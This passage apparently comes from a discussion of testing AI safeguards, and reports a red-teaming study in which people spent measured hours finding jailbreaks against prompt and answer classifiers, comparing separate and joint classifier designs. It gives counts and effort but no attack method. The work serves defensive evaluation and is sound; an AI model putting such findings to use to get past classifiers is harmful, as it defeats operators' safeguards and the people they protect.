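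Adapted tests can also measure how much work an attack takes, as Cunningham and colleagues did by recording their red teamers' hours. With separate prompt and answer classifiers, the red teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on all the test questions, after an average of 27 hours each. With a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together, they found one, after 100 hours. The final system's only serious failure took 30 hours to find and didn't work on every question. There were very few cases, and some of the hours are people's own estimates. But an operator can still compare these times with the effort a likely attacker would make. Few pupils, for example, would keep trying for 27 hours to get an answer about casinos.
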